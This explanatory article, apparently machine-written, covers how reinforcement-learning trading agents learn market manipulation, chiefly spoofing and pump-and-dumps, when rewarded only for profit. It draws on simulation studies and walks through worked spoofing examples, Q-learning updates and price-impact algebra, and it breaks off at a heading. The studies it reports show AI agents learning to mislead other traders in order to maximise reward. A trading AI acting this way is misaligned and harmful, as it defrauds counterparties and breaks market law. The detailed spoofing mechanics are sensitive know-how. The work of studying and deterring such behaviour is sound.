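# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to manipulate markets, and what reward design can do about it

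## Markets, manipulation and agents that learn from reward

Market manipulation means trading, or appearing to trade, in order to move a price away from the level that honest buying and selling would produce. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. An automated trading program that is rewarded for profit may discover manipulation as a way to earn it.

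In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) placed a learning program in a simulated stock market. Its reward was only the money it gained or lost each time it closed a position, less a small fee for every request it sent to the exchange. In training, the program learned to spoof. A spoofer who owns stock places further buy orders that she does not mean to fill, waits for others to bid up the price in response, sells to them and cancels the orders. A detector that Byrd had trained on a hand-written spoofer gave the program's behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program's mean profit was $61,764, against $517 for a fixed honest strategy in the same market. This is an example of learned manipulation, in which an agent arrives at a price-distorting strategy by maximising reward, without anyone programming that strategy into it.

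### The order book and price impact

Orders that never trade can move a price because other traders can see them. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Limit order books* that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through an order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. The order book below uses the prices from their worked example, but with quantities in round hundreds.

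| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $1.55 | 400 |
| Sell | $1.54 | 200 |
| Sell | $1.53 | 300 |
| Buy | $1.50 | 200 |
| Buy | $1.49 | 100 |

Every line consists of limit orders, which are commitments to trade up to some quantity at the stated price or a better one. The highest buying price, $1.50, is the bid, and the lowest selling price, $1.53, is the ask. The spread is the difference between them, three cents, and the mid-price is halfway between them, at $1.515. A market maker keeps offers open on both sides and earns the spread. A trader who does not want to wait sends a market order, which trades at once with the best offers on the other side.

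Suppose someone buys 500 shares with a market order. She takes the 300 shares at $1.53 and the 200 at $1.54, paying an average of $1.534 a share. The cheapest remaining offer is now $1.55, so the mid-price has risen by a cent to $1.525, though there has been no news about the company.

Suppose instead that she places a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at $1.49. Nothing trades, and neither the bid nor the ask changes. But the buying side of the book has grown from 300 shares to 2,300, against 900 on the selling side, and traders who forecast prices from that imbalance will expect a rise. She can withdraw the order at any time before it trades, but if a large seller arrives first, she has to buy the shares. Byrd suspects that accidents of this kind caused his agent's rare but very large losses.

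Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) separates permanent impact, which shifts the market price and so affects all later orders, from temporary impact, which affects only the price of the order that caused it. In the example, the buyer of 500 shares paid 0.4 cents a share more than the first quoted price. If new sellers soon come in at $1.53, the impact was only temporary. If other traders conclude that she knows something they don't and raise their own prices, part of the rise persists. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) adds a third kind, transient impact, which fades gradually. The exact form of these effects determines whether a trader can buy, push the price up and sell at a profit before it falls back.

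### Four forms of manipulation

A spoofer places orders she intends to cancel, so that other traders misread supply or demand and change their prices. She then trades on the opposite side at the better price and cancels the misleading orders.

Pinging is sending small orders into the spread and cancelling them almost at once to find large orders that the book does not display. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) treats it as closely related to spoofing, though regulators do not class pinging as illegal.

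In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys an asset to raise its price, then sells at the higher price. The scheme depends on people who will buy near the top, such as positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

A benchmark is a published figure, computed from market prices, that is used to settle other contracts. A trader can therefore lose money pushing the price while the benchmark is being set, but gain more on the contracts. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues mention that brokers similarly move the closing price to make their own performance look better to customers.

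### How a trading agent learns

Byrd's agent also illustrates the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state, here a short list of yes-or-no facts such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would beat its profit target. It then takes one of six actions: buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, refresh that offer, cancel all open orders, sell the holding, or do nothing. The reward is the number it receives after each action, here usually a small fee and occasionally a gain or a loss. The return is the sum of present and later rewards, with later ones usually discounted (this is different from the return on an investment). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

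The agent starts without knowing which actions bring reward, so it has to explore. In one common scheme, the agent usually takes the action that has looked best so far but, with some small probability, takes a random one. Byrd's main agent instead chose every action at random, with higher probabilities for those that had looked more valuable so far. Without exploration, an agent that had never placed and then cancelled an offer could not learn what happens when it does.

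Q-learning, the method Byrd used, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest entry for that state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. In Byrd's experiments, it began at 1 for each entry and fell to 0.1 with repeated visits.

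Suppose an agent holds stock and places an offer to buy more, slightly below the bid. Its current estimate for this action is 10, and the exchange charges a fee of 1, so r is −1. Other traders see the offer and bid the price up. In the new state the best action is to sell, which has an entry of 60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracketed term is −1 + 54 − 10 = 43, so the entry for the buy offer rises from 10 to 14.3. If the same thing happened every time, that entry would settle at 53.

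The offer earned nothing and cost a fee, yet its value went up, because it led to a state in which selling pays. The arithmetic would be identical if the price had risen on good news. Nothing in the update separates a rise that the agent foresaw from one that it caused by misleading people. (How value travels back across longer delays is the problem of credit assignment.)

The classic survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that the table converges to the correct values however the agent explores, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough. This guarantee assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, so it no longer holds when the environment includes other programs that are also learning.

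A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states the agent has never met. An actor-critic method trains two networks. The critic estimates the return, and the actor chooses actions and shifts towards those with high estimated returns. This lets the agent trade any quantity instead of choosing from a short list. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) use a method of this type in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*

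Reward misspecification is a gap between what an agent is rewarded for and what its designers want. Byrd's imagined practitioner wants profit from lawful trading but rewards the agent for any profit. Whether such a gap matters depends on the task. Hafsi and Vittori train an agent to buy a set number of shares within half an hour, and subtract from its reward a penalty for the order-book depth that each order uses up. The agent's buying raises the price it pays, so keeping its price impact small increases its reward and is also what its designers want. An agent that may sell again afterwards can benefit from pushing the price up.

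### Why the experiments run in simulated markets

Much of this research uses simulators such as *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), which is modelled on the NASDAQ exchange. Its matching engine pairs each incoming order with the best-priced order on the other side, choosing the oldest when prices tie. Orders can be partly filled or cancelled. Hafsi and Vittori use the standard configuration of scripted agents: 1,000 noise traders, who place random orders; 102 value traders, who trade towards an estimate of what the asset is worth; 12 momentum traders, who follow recent price movements; and market makers, who renew their quotes every second. Byrd's spoofing experiments used 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 value traders, and 10 fast traders who predict the next price movement from the order book.

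Researchers cannot run controlled comparisons on a real exchange because, as Byrd and colleagues point out, they cannot both buy and not buy a million shares of IBM at ten on the same morning. The ABIDES simulator can run the same day twice with a single change. Each simulated trader draws random numbers from its own source, so any difference between the runs comes from that change. Public market data are also anonymous, so researchers cannot follow one trader's sequence of orders. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, gives two further reasons to use simulation. Theorists have no workable account of how several large learning algorithms reach equilibrium together, and researchers have no data on which firms run which algorithms.

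An early ABIDES experiment suggests how a reward can go wrong. Byrd and colleagues added one agent to a market of 100 background traders and had it place one large buy order at a fixed time of day. The price stayed higher for a good while afterwards. The agent's average profit grew from $2,633, when its order equalled 30% of the shares on offer near the best price, to $12,502 at 190%, although the profit per share fell from $2.14 to $1.60. The agent was scripted to buy once and never sell, so its profit came from valuing its holding at a price that its own purchase had raised. A mark-to-market reward counts such gains before any sale, so it would have rewarded the agent for moving the market.

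Goldstein argues that results from simulation should carry over well because an algorithm, unlike a human subject, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is fair for the learning agents, but it leaves out the scripted traders they profit from. When Byrd's agent was free to spoof, the order-book trader nearest the exchange lost $214,718 on average and the other nine lost $756,587 each, yet they were scripted to keep relying on the order book. On a real exchange, some would stop relying on it or run out of capital. The simulations are therefore better evidence that an agent can find a manipulative strategy than of how much it would earn with it.

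### Three grades of "learned"

Studies that report learned manipulation differ greatly in how much the designers gave the agent. We can sort them into three grades: timing, assembly and coordination.

In timing, the designers supply a manipulative action and the agent works out when to use it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues give their trader four honest actions, four manipulative ones and the option of doing nothing. They also specify that a manipulative order can remove an obstacle representing poor liquidity. Manipulation was optimal in most states, but when they raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. This result helps indicate how large a fine must be to deter manipulation, but it doesn't show whether an agent could discover manipulation on its own. For spoofing, they also computed the best policy from a complete description of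 the environment, so the spoofer did not have to learn by trial and error.

Assembly is harder for the agent because it has to build the manipulation out of innocent actions. Byrd's case is an example. Honest traders also buy, place offers, cancel them and sell, and only the sequence makes these actions spoofing. Byrd fixed the size of the offers and their distance from the best price, and he checked beforehand with a hand-written policy that spoofing would be profitable. The agent found the sequence by itself within those settings.

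In coordination, several learners manipulate a price together. Goldstein reports simulations with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which algorithms that never communicate push an asset's price further than its underlying value has changed, then let it come back, at the expense of momentum traders. Only agents with some ability to plan ahead did this; a simpler form of Q-learning did not produce the same price path.

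An agent's list of actions is not always enough to classify a study. In the study by Tsaknaki and colleagues, the agent may buy or sell any quantity within a limit at each step, which looks like assembly, and it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the last. But a good part of this pattern comes from the design. The reward, as printed, is the price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost, so it favours buying at every step, and the rules of the environment force the final sale. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead.

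Other work falls outside the three grades. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models manipulation and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) by rewarding agents directly for following price momentum and for trading a lot. Its results therefore cannot show whether agents rewarded only for profit would have learned to do the same.

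## Why a trader can profit from moving the price

An agent that seeks profit can learn manipulation only in a market where manipulation is profitable. It isn't obvious that such a market exists, because a trader who buys heavily raises the price she pays, and when she sells, she lowers the price she receives. These effects might cancel, leaving her with only the trading costs. Whether they do depends on how the price responds to trades of different sizes, which can be worked out with algebra before any agent starts learning.

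### Round trips and dynamic arbitrage

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) considers a trader who has no forecast of the price but knows how it reacts to trades. She makes a round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with her holding no stock. If some round trip has a positive expected profit, the market allows dynamic arbitrage, which the paper calls price manipulation. Since she has no forecast, the profit can come only from her own effect on the price.

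Textbook arbitrage is a riskless gain at prices known in advance. Dynamic arbitrage is weaker because the trader may lose money on any given day, as news and other people's orders move the price while she holds stock. Huberman and Stanzl also define a stronger opportunity, quasi-arbitrage, in which she can make the expected profit grow without limit, both in money and relative to its standard deviation, by choosing ever larger round trips. They call a market with quasi-arbitrage unviable, because a trader who weighs profit against risk would always want to trade more.

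### When every round trip loses

The market in which Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent follows two short equations. At each step t the trader buys vₜ units, with a negative number for a sale. Her trade changes the price permanently by f(vₜ), and random noise is added:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + noise, where f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

She trades at the previous price plus the temporary impact:

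execution price = Sₜ₋₁ + κ · vₜ

The constant θ sets the strength of the permanent impact and κ that of the temporary impact, and sign(v) is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. The exponent δ determines how the permanent impact grows with the size of the trade. The growth is linear when δ = 1, so doubling the trade doubles the impact, and concave when δ is below 1, so doubling the trade less than doubles the impact.

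Her cash flow is what she receives from sales minus what she pays for purchases. The starting price drops out because her trades add up to zero, and the noise averages to zero. The expected cash flow is then

E[X] = −Σ vₜ · [f(v₁) + … + f(vₜ₋₁)] − κ · Σ vₜ²

The bracket is the price change that her earlier trades have caused by step t. She gains when she sells after raising the price, and the last term is the cost of temporary impact.

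Now let the impact be linear, so that f(v) = θv. The first term becomes −θ times the sum of the products of all pairs of trades. The trades add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero. Multiplied out, that square is Σvₜ² plus twice the sum of the pairs, which means that the pairs add up to −½Σvₜ². Therefore

E[X] = (θ/2 − κ) · Σ vₜ²

The formula does not depend on the order or timing of the trades. If κ is greater than θ/2, every round trip loses money on average, and the best policy is not to trade. An agent that maximises its cash flow in this market therefore has no profitable manipulation to learn. Huberman and Stanzl prove a more general version, in which the permanent impact must be linear but the immediate price reaction can take many shapes, as long as it is symmetric and at least half as large as the permanent impact.

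### Why concave impact changes the answer

Tsaknaki and colleagues used the constants θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1. Since κ is six times θ/2, every round trip would lose money under linear impact. The table compares the two cases for a trader who buys 0.07 units twenty times and then sells all 1.4 units at once, with prices and money in millionths.

| | Concave impact (δ = 0.1) | Linear impact (δ = 1) |
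|---|---|---|
| Price rise from one purchase | 76.6 | 7.0 |
| Price rise from all twenty | 1,533.0 | 140.0 |
| Gain from selling after the rise | 1,126.7 | 102.9 |
| Cost of temporary impact | 617.4 | 617.4 |
| Expected cash flow | +509.3 | −514.5 |

On average, a purchase comes after 9.5 earlier ones, while the sale comes after all twenty. Each unit therefore gains 10.5 times the small price rise from one purchase, and the 1.4 units together gain 14.7 times that rise. The temporary cost is κ × (20 × 0.07² + 1.4²), nearly all of it from the final sale. The same trades make about 0.00051 under concave impact and lose about as much under linear impact.

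The difference comes from splitting the purchases. A single order for 1.4 units would have raised the price by 103 millionths, but twenty small orders raise it by 1,533. Selling everything in one order lowers the price by only 103, so it ends well above its starting point even though she has sold every unit she bought.

The profit is limited in this model because, as she scales up all her trades, the gain grows roughly in proportion to their size, but the temporary cost grows with the square of their size. Purchases of 0.07 are close to the best size for this pattern, and the profit disappears at about 0.14. She can do better by selling more gradually. Under the formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues derive for strategies with one buying speed and one selling speed, the best plan over the same 21 steps is to buy about 0.18 units eighteen times and then sell about 1.10 units three times. This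 earns roughly 0.00104, twice as much.

These figures are averages. At the lowest of the three noise levels in the experiments, the outcome of the twenty-purchase round trip has a standard deviation of about 0.0075, about fifteen times its expected gain, so the expected gain doesn't establish that an agent could learn the trade from data. The model also leaves out the spread and the exchange's fees. A charge of more than 0.00018 per unit on every purchase and sale would eliminate the profit from this round trip.

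Trading fees do not remove the problem in general. The proof by Huberman and Stanzl allows the trader to make as many trades as she likes. If purchases of some size move the price up by more than equal sales move it down, she can buy that amount m times and then sell it m times. Her gain from the price rise grows with m², while total per-share commissions grow only with m, so with enough trades the gain exceeds the commissions. The same reasoning shows that she can profit from any other nonlinear price impact. She buys in the order size that moves the price most per unit and sells in the size that moves it least. Under concave impact, that means buying in small orders and selling in large ones.

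### Impact that changes or fades

Linear impact is not enough to prevent manipulation if its strength varies over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which the price starts at 10, and each unit traded moves it by 1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. The trader buys one unit at 11 and another at 12, then sells both at 12, so she spends 23 and receives 24. She pushed the price up while the market was thin, meaning that small orders moved it a long way, and sold once the market was deep enough to absorb her sale. This strategy fails if the market gets thinner over time instead.

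Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extended the analysis to impact that fades. He required that trading never earn money on average, and showed that this condition links the shape of the impact to the speed of its decay. Researchers often assume that impact decays exponentially, losing the same fraction in each unit of time, but he showed that this is compatible only with linear impact. A simulator that combines exponential decay with concave impact therefore contains a dynamic arbitrage.

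A similar problem arises across assets, since buying one can move the price of another. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (Schneider and Lillo, 2016) extends Gatheral's condition to this case and derives limits on the size and form of these effects that researchers can check against market data.

### How concave real markets are

There is good evidence that price impact grows less than proportionately with order size. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (Farmer, Gerig and colleagues, 2010) reports this for large orders that traders split into pieces. This alone doesn't establish an opportunity for dynamic arbitrage, because temporary impact can be concave without creating one. The opportunity depends on permanent impact, and measurements of that are closer to linear. *Executing large orders in a microscopic market model* (2009) cites an estimated exponent of 0.9 ± 0.1 for permanent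 impact, which is consistent with linearity. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* gives an exponent of 0.6 for temporary impact.

The example used δ = 0.1. With δ = 0.9 and the other constants unchanged, the same twenty purchases and one sale lose about 0.00048. In theory a profitable version of the pattern still exists, but each purchase would have to be smaller than about 0.00000002 units, and any fee would exceed the gain. The example shows that market manipulation can be profitable, but a trader could probably earn far less from this mechanism on a stock exchange.

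The estimates are disputed. In *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, Guéant (2013) considers linear permanent impact unrealistic and argues that, under a different model, impact can be nonlinear without allowing dynamic arbitrage. For example, if the price depended only on the trader's net purchases, selling the stock again would take the price back down the same curve, however she divided up her orders. Huberman and Stanzl note that several empirical studies had found nonlinear impact, and that some had found that large purchases move prices more than large sales. Read literally, those results would mean that manipulation was feasible, but Huberman and Stanzl suggest that the studies may have mistaken immediate impact for permanent impact, or wrongly assumed that impact stays constant over time.

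### Profit from other traders' reactions

So far the price has followed a fixed formula, and the theorem assumes that other traders' orders are random and unrelated to what the manipulator does. But real traders respond to price movements, and a manipulator who can predict their response has another way to profit, even when price impact is linear.

Suppose δ = 1 in the model above, and the trader buys one unit and then sells it. She loses 0.0005. Now suppose there are also positive-feedback traders, who buy when they see the price rise, and their buying raises it by a further 0.0006 before she sells. She now gains 0.0001, because her purchase led others to buy, which raised her selling price at no cost to her.

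A manipulator can also exploit habits other than trend-following. *Behavior Based Manipulation* models investors who are less willing to sell shares that have lost money than shares that have gained, and in that model a manipulator profits from a pump-and-dump. The bias plausibly helps her both when she buys and when she sells, because investors with gains are ready to sell to her as the price climbs, and when it falls they hold on, so fewer of them compete with her to sell.

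In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether an automated search would find a strategy of this kind. He trained a genetic algorithm to trade in a simulated market, without intending it to manipulate prices. A genetic algorithm starts with random candidates and scores each one. It then makes new candidates by combining parts of the high scorers with a few random changes, and repeats the process many times.

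The algorithm discovered how to manipulate the market. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe its strategy as a pump-and-dump pattern that arose through feedback with trend-following traders, the same mechanism as in the two-trade example above.

Unlike reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm scores a whole strategy at once, without having to work out which early purchase made a later sale worthwhile. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn that connection from step-by-step rewards, and its policy can respond to what it observes along the way. But in that market a pump-and-dump scored better than the alternatives the search had tried, so an agent trained there by reinforcement learning to maximise the same score would have the same incentive to find it.

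## Learning to spoof the order book

A spoofer can move a price just by displaying an order, whereas a trader who pushes up a price by buying has to pay for the stock. If no one fills the spoofer's order before she cancels it, moving the price costs her nothing.

### One spoof, step by step

A trader wants to sell her 100 shares. The best bid is $1.50 for 200 shares and the best ask is $1.53 for 300. A market order would bring in $150 at once. She would rather sell at the ask, so she places a genuine limit order to sell 100 shares at $1.53, behind the 300 already waiting there. She then places a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at $1.50, which she intends to cancel.

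| | Shares at the bid | Shares at the ask | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 300 | −0.20 |
| After the genuine sell order | 200 | 400 | −0.33 |
| After the large buy order | 2,200 | 400 | +0.69 |

The imbalance is the number of shares at the best bid minus the number at the best ask, divided by their sum. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) calls a book buy-heavy when the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between.

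Other traders see the demand and suspect good news. Some who had planned to wait now pay the ask, buying the 300 shares ahead of hers and then her 100 for $153. She then cancels the large order, having made $3 more than if she had sold at once.

But suppose a fund sells 1,000 shares with a market order before the buyers arrive. The traders ahead of her in the queue buy the first 200, and she has to buy the other 800 at $1.50. If she can only resell them at $1.48, she loses $16, more than five times the gain she hoped for.

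Trading on real exchanges does vary with the imbalance. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured this for Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023. Market orders to buy arrived 0.176 times a second when the book was neutral and 0.525 when it was buy-heavy. An offer to sell at the best ask had a 12.9% chance of trading within a second in a neutral book and 19.1% in a buy-heavy one.

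### When spoofing is the best policy

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues model spoofing as a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, actions and rewards, and by the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Their trader is building up holdings of two futures contracts in a rising market. Her possible holdings form a grid with two rows and three columns, and she moves around it by buying and selling. Her goal is the top right cell, but the top middle cell is blocked because nobody is selling the contract she would need to enter it. A spoof moves the obstacle to the cell below.

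Each trade reduces the reward by 1, reaching the goal adds 1, doing nothing leaves it unchanged, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. From the top left cell, an honest trader has to go around the obstacle, which takes four moves, while a spoofer needs only two.

This difference explains why a charge of 4.53 for each manipulative action was enough to make honest trading optimal. The figures fit if the trader keeps receiving the reward of 1 at every step after she reaches the goal, which makes the goal worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The two routes are then worth

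honest: −(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) + 0.95⁴ × 20 = 12.58

spoofing at a charge of c: −c − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 = 17.10 − c

They are equal at c = 4.52, so 4.53 is just enough to deter spoofing. The deterrent has to outweigh the value of the time that a spoof saves. In the model, the trader pays it for every spoof, but if regulators caught only one spoof in ten, the fine on top of the ordinary cost would have to be about 35 instead of 3.53.

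Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also tried making spoofs unreliable and concluded that this works less well than fines. Even when a spoof had only a 10% chance of moving the obstacle, manipulative actions remained optimal in most states. But in the top left cell, where the obstacle was in the way, the best action was now to go round it. Most of the manipulative actions that remained optimal were only as good as honest ones that led in the same direction. These results are therefore weak evidence against making spoofs unreliable.

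Pinging needs a different model, a partially observable Markov decision process, because the trader can't see whether there is a hidden order. Her observations fit more than one state, so she acts on a belief that assigns a probability to each state. The same observation may mean that there is a hidden seller, or that there is none and pinging may lose money. When all actions cost the same, pinging was optimal after each of the five observations, and honest trading was equally good after only one of them. Once each ping cost 4.91, only honest actions were optimal. Since pinging is legal, the paper treats this cost as a higher transaction fee.

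In a separate simulation on stock index prices over 92-day periods, buying and holding earned 5.83% on average, honest active trading 6.85% and spoofing 7.68%. Spoofing's advantage of 0.83 percentage points over honest active trading is small compared with the standard deviation of profits, which was about 6 points for both strategies.

These results show when manipulation pays, not that an agent would invent it, because the designers supplied the manipulative actions. They also chose the grid so that manipulation could be optimal, and acknowledge that it might not be in others.

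### Spoofing without a spoofing action

Cartea and colleagues gave their agent no action that manipulates the market by itself. The agent trades for a market maker, and at each step it observes her inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It has seven possible actions: offer to buy or sell one unit at the best price, place a large order to buy or sell at the best price, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Limit orders that haven't traded expire before the next step.

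The reward is the change in the market maker's wealth minus αq², where q is her inventory and α sets the size of the penalty for holding it. When one of her limit orders trades, she earns half the spread. If she holds two units and buys a third, the penalty rises from 4α to 9α per step.

Suppose she holds stock and wants to sell. To manipulate the market, she places a large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then offers stock for sale at the next step. The large order has lapsed by then, but the book is still buy-heavy because other traders in the model react with a delay.

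The agent has to put this sequence together itself, as Byrd's agent did, but the designers gave it an action well suited to spoofing, the large order. In the model, at most one unit of a large order can trade, so its expected immediate reward is the same as a small order's. The only reason to choose it is its effect on the book. García Arenas acknowledges that a market maker who was not manipulating would not use it.

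As α rises, the best action for a market maker who holds stock can change from a small buy order to a large buy order, then to a large sell order, a small sell order and finally an immediate sale. Manipulation is optimal when α is in a range where a large buy order is best now and an offer to sell is best once the book has tilted. Cartea and colleagues prove that, if large orders reliably tilt the book, such a range exists under two main conditions. Offers to sell must trade more often than offers to buy when the book is buy-heavy, and less often when it is sell-heavy.

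The large order often trades too. In a sell-heavy Apple book, a buy order at the best price has a 22.0% chance of trading within a second. A market maker with a low inventory cost may welcome this, because she earns half the spread on the purchase and then has a better chance of selling. García Arenas calls this manipulation for a round-trip trade and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would prefer the large order not to trade, which occur at higher values of α within the manipulative range.

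The Apple figures give a rough estimate of the gain when holding inventory costs almost nothing. A market maker who always quotes on the side where she is more likely to trade would complete about 18.2 trades in 100 seconds. If she alternated large buy and sell orders, and each one tilted the book as intended, she would complete about 20.5, or 13% more.

A high enough inventory cost, α, removes the incentive to manipulate, and García Arenas derives a value that guarantees this. For Apple at one-second intervals, this value is about nine times the spread. García Arenas puts realistic values several orders of magnitude below the spread, since nobody would want to make markets at higher ones. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone designing a trading agent, although manipulation may stop being optimal well below the guaranteed level. That level is also proportional to the spread,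 so the range of α that allows manipulation disappears as the spread approaches zero.

### Which algorithms the result covers

The proof applies to any algorithm that reaches the optimal stationary policy, which is the best fixed rule for choosing an action from the current inventory and the tilt of the book. Q-learning does so when its convergence guarantee holds. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, an earlier version of the work, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas distinguish this manipulation from the unintended behaviour of algorithms that fail to maximise their objective. The manipulation comes from maximising the objective successfully, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem.

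The result doesn't cover algorithms that fall short of the optimum. One that explores too little or stops training early might settle on honest trading, or on some other form of manipulation. A neural network might estimate the values too roughly to detect a gain of a few per cent. The agent must also give some weight to later rewards, since the large order brings a reward only at the next step. The proof doesn't establish how much experience an algorithm would need.

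### The test on Nasdaq data

García Arenas tested the two conditions on Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla shares, with decisions every 5, 1 or 0.5 seconds. To estimate how often offers trade, he added an imaginary one-unit order to the back of the queue and checked whether it would have traded before the next decision. Both conditions held in all 18 combinations of stock and interval. In further simulations, manipulation remained optimal for some values of α when the price had a trend, when the agent could quote at several prices, and when two units of the large order could trade.

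The Nasdaq test shows that offers trade more often when the order book is imbalanced in the right direction. It doesn't show that a spoofer could create that imbalance, because nobody placed the large orders. Natural imbalances may partly reflect real demand, and other traders might ignore an order that expires after one second.

The size of the order would be a smaller problem. Based on average queue sizes, a buy order for about 620 Apple shares or 125 Microsoft shares would be enough to make the book buy-heavy, though it would take about 3,700 shares for Intel. The conditions still hold if the order sometimes fails to produce the intended tilt. The maximum failure rate is between 20% and 50% for most of the stocks. For Cisco and Intel, it is between 4% and 20%, depending on the interval.

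### Two market makers

Cartea and colleagues also put two market makers in the same market, the first with ten times the inventory cost of the second. If they place large orders on opposite sides, the orders offset each other. In one version, each algorithm trained only on its own. In the other, after training alone, they trained together by Q-learning until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps.

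Cartea and colleagues conclude that algorithms trained together learn to coordinate. If both start with no inventory, they exploit each other's large orders and manipulate more. If both start with inventory, the second does most of the manipulating, so that their orders don't clash.

The first of these claims is doubtful, because the comparison figures for each market maker trading alone seem to be in the wrong columns. In the printed figures for Amazon at half-second intervals, the first market maker, starting with four units, averages 14.52 manipulations in one column and 17.37 in another. These should match, because the columns differ only in the inventory of the second market maker, which isn't trading in this comparison. If the first three figures in each row belong to the first market maker and the last three to the second, the discrepancy disappears for all six stocks. The table below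 uses this order for Amazon and gives the average number of manipulative sequences in 50 steps for the first and second market maker.

| Starting inventory | Alone | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 and 32.4 | 30.7 and 32.8 | 21.3 and 32.1 |
| Four units each | 14.5 and 17.4 | 16.2 and 18.3 | 1.2 and 15.2 |
| Four units, and four units short | 14.5 and 14.5 | 22.1 and 18.3 | 1.1 and 14.4 |

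On this reading, training together changes the second market maker's behaviour only a little, while the first manipulates less and almost stops if it starts with inventory. When both start without inventory, they place fewer manipulative orders in total than if each traded alone, in all 18 combinations of stock and interval. The evidence suggests that two learners can divide up manipulation without communicating, but not that training together produces more of it. These figures are counts of orders, not profits, so they don't establish that either market maker benefits.

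### Which markets are most exposed

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues compared spoofing in nine simulated markets. Each had a market maker, a spoofer and 24 other traders, half of whom used the order book to decide what to bid. In the most liquid market, the market maker's quotes began 8 ticks above and below the asset's estimated value, with successive quotes on each side 10 ticks apart (a tick is the smallest price step). In the least liquid market, they began 128 ticks away and were spaced 100 ticks apart.

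Whenever the spoofer arrived, it placed an order to buy 200 units one tick below the best bid and an order to sell one unit. The designers fixed everything except the price of the sell order. One version of the spoofer learned this price by reinforcement learning over 2,500 simulated sessions. Another set the price a fixed distance above the estimated value, and Gu and colleagues searched for the best distance. The best distance was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. In liquid markets the spoofer did best by selling more units at a small profit. In thin markets it sold fewer units but made much more on each, and its total profit was higher.

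The traders who use the order book estimate how likely a bid is to succeed from recent orders. Unfilled bids count as evidence that lower bids will fail too, and they count for more the longer they wait. Suppose a trader has six pieces of evidence that a low bid would succeed and two that it would fail, for an estimate of 75%. If the spoofer's bids for 200 units have waited above that price for 50 time steps, they count as 20 more failures. The estimate falls to 21%, so the trader bids higher.

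A market maker with many quotes close to the asset's value weakens this effect. Its cheap offers to sell are evidence that low bids can succeed. They also compete with the spoofer's own sell order, so the spoofer has to lower its price to sell.

Traders who relied on the order book generally lost money to the two better spoofers, and lost most in thin markets. Traders who ignored the book gained on average, because they could sell to the misled traders at higher prices. Speed helped the spoofer most in liquid markets. A spoofer that arrived about every 50 time steps instead of every 167 made 34.5% more profit in the most liquid market and 12.6% more in the least liquid. The slower spoofer also had to buy more units through its own misleading orders, especially in thin markets.

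Tight quotes discourage spoofing in the simulation, which agrees with what Cartea and colleagues found about narrow spreads. But the simulated market maker bases its quotes on an accurate estimate of value and ignores the order book, so a spoofer cannot mislead it. García Arenas cites a survey of Dutch trading firms by their regulator, which found that order-book imbalance is one of the main inputs to the firms' algorithms. A market maker that used imbalance might raise its quotes in response to a spoof, and would then offer less protection against spoofing.

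Studies of two real exchanges found more spoofing where prices were volatile, but they differ on which assets spoofers target. García Arenas cites a study of the Korea Exchange which found that spoofers tend to target smaller companies with low-priced shares. A study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange found that spoofing was concentrated in heavily traded, high-priced assets.

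## Moving a benchmark at a loss, and the law's requirement of intent

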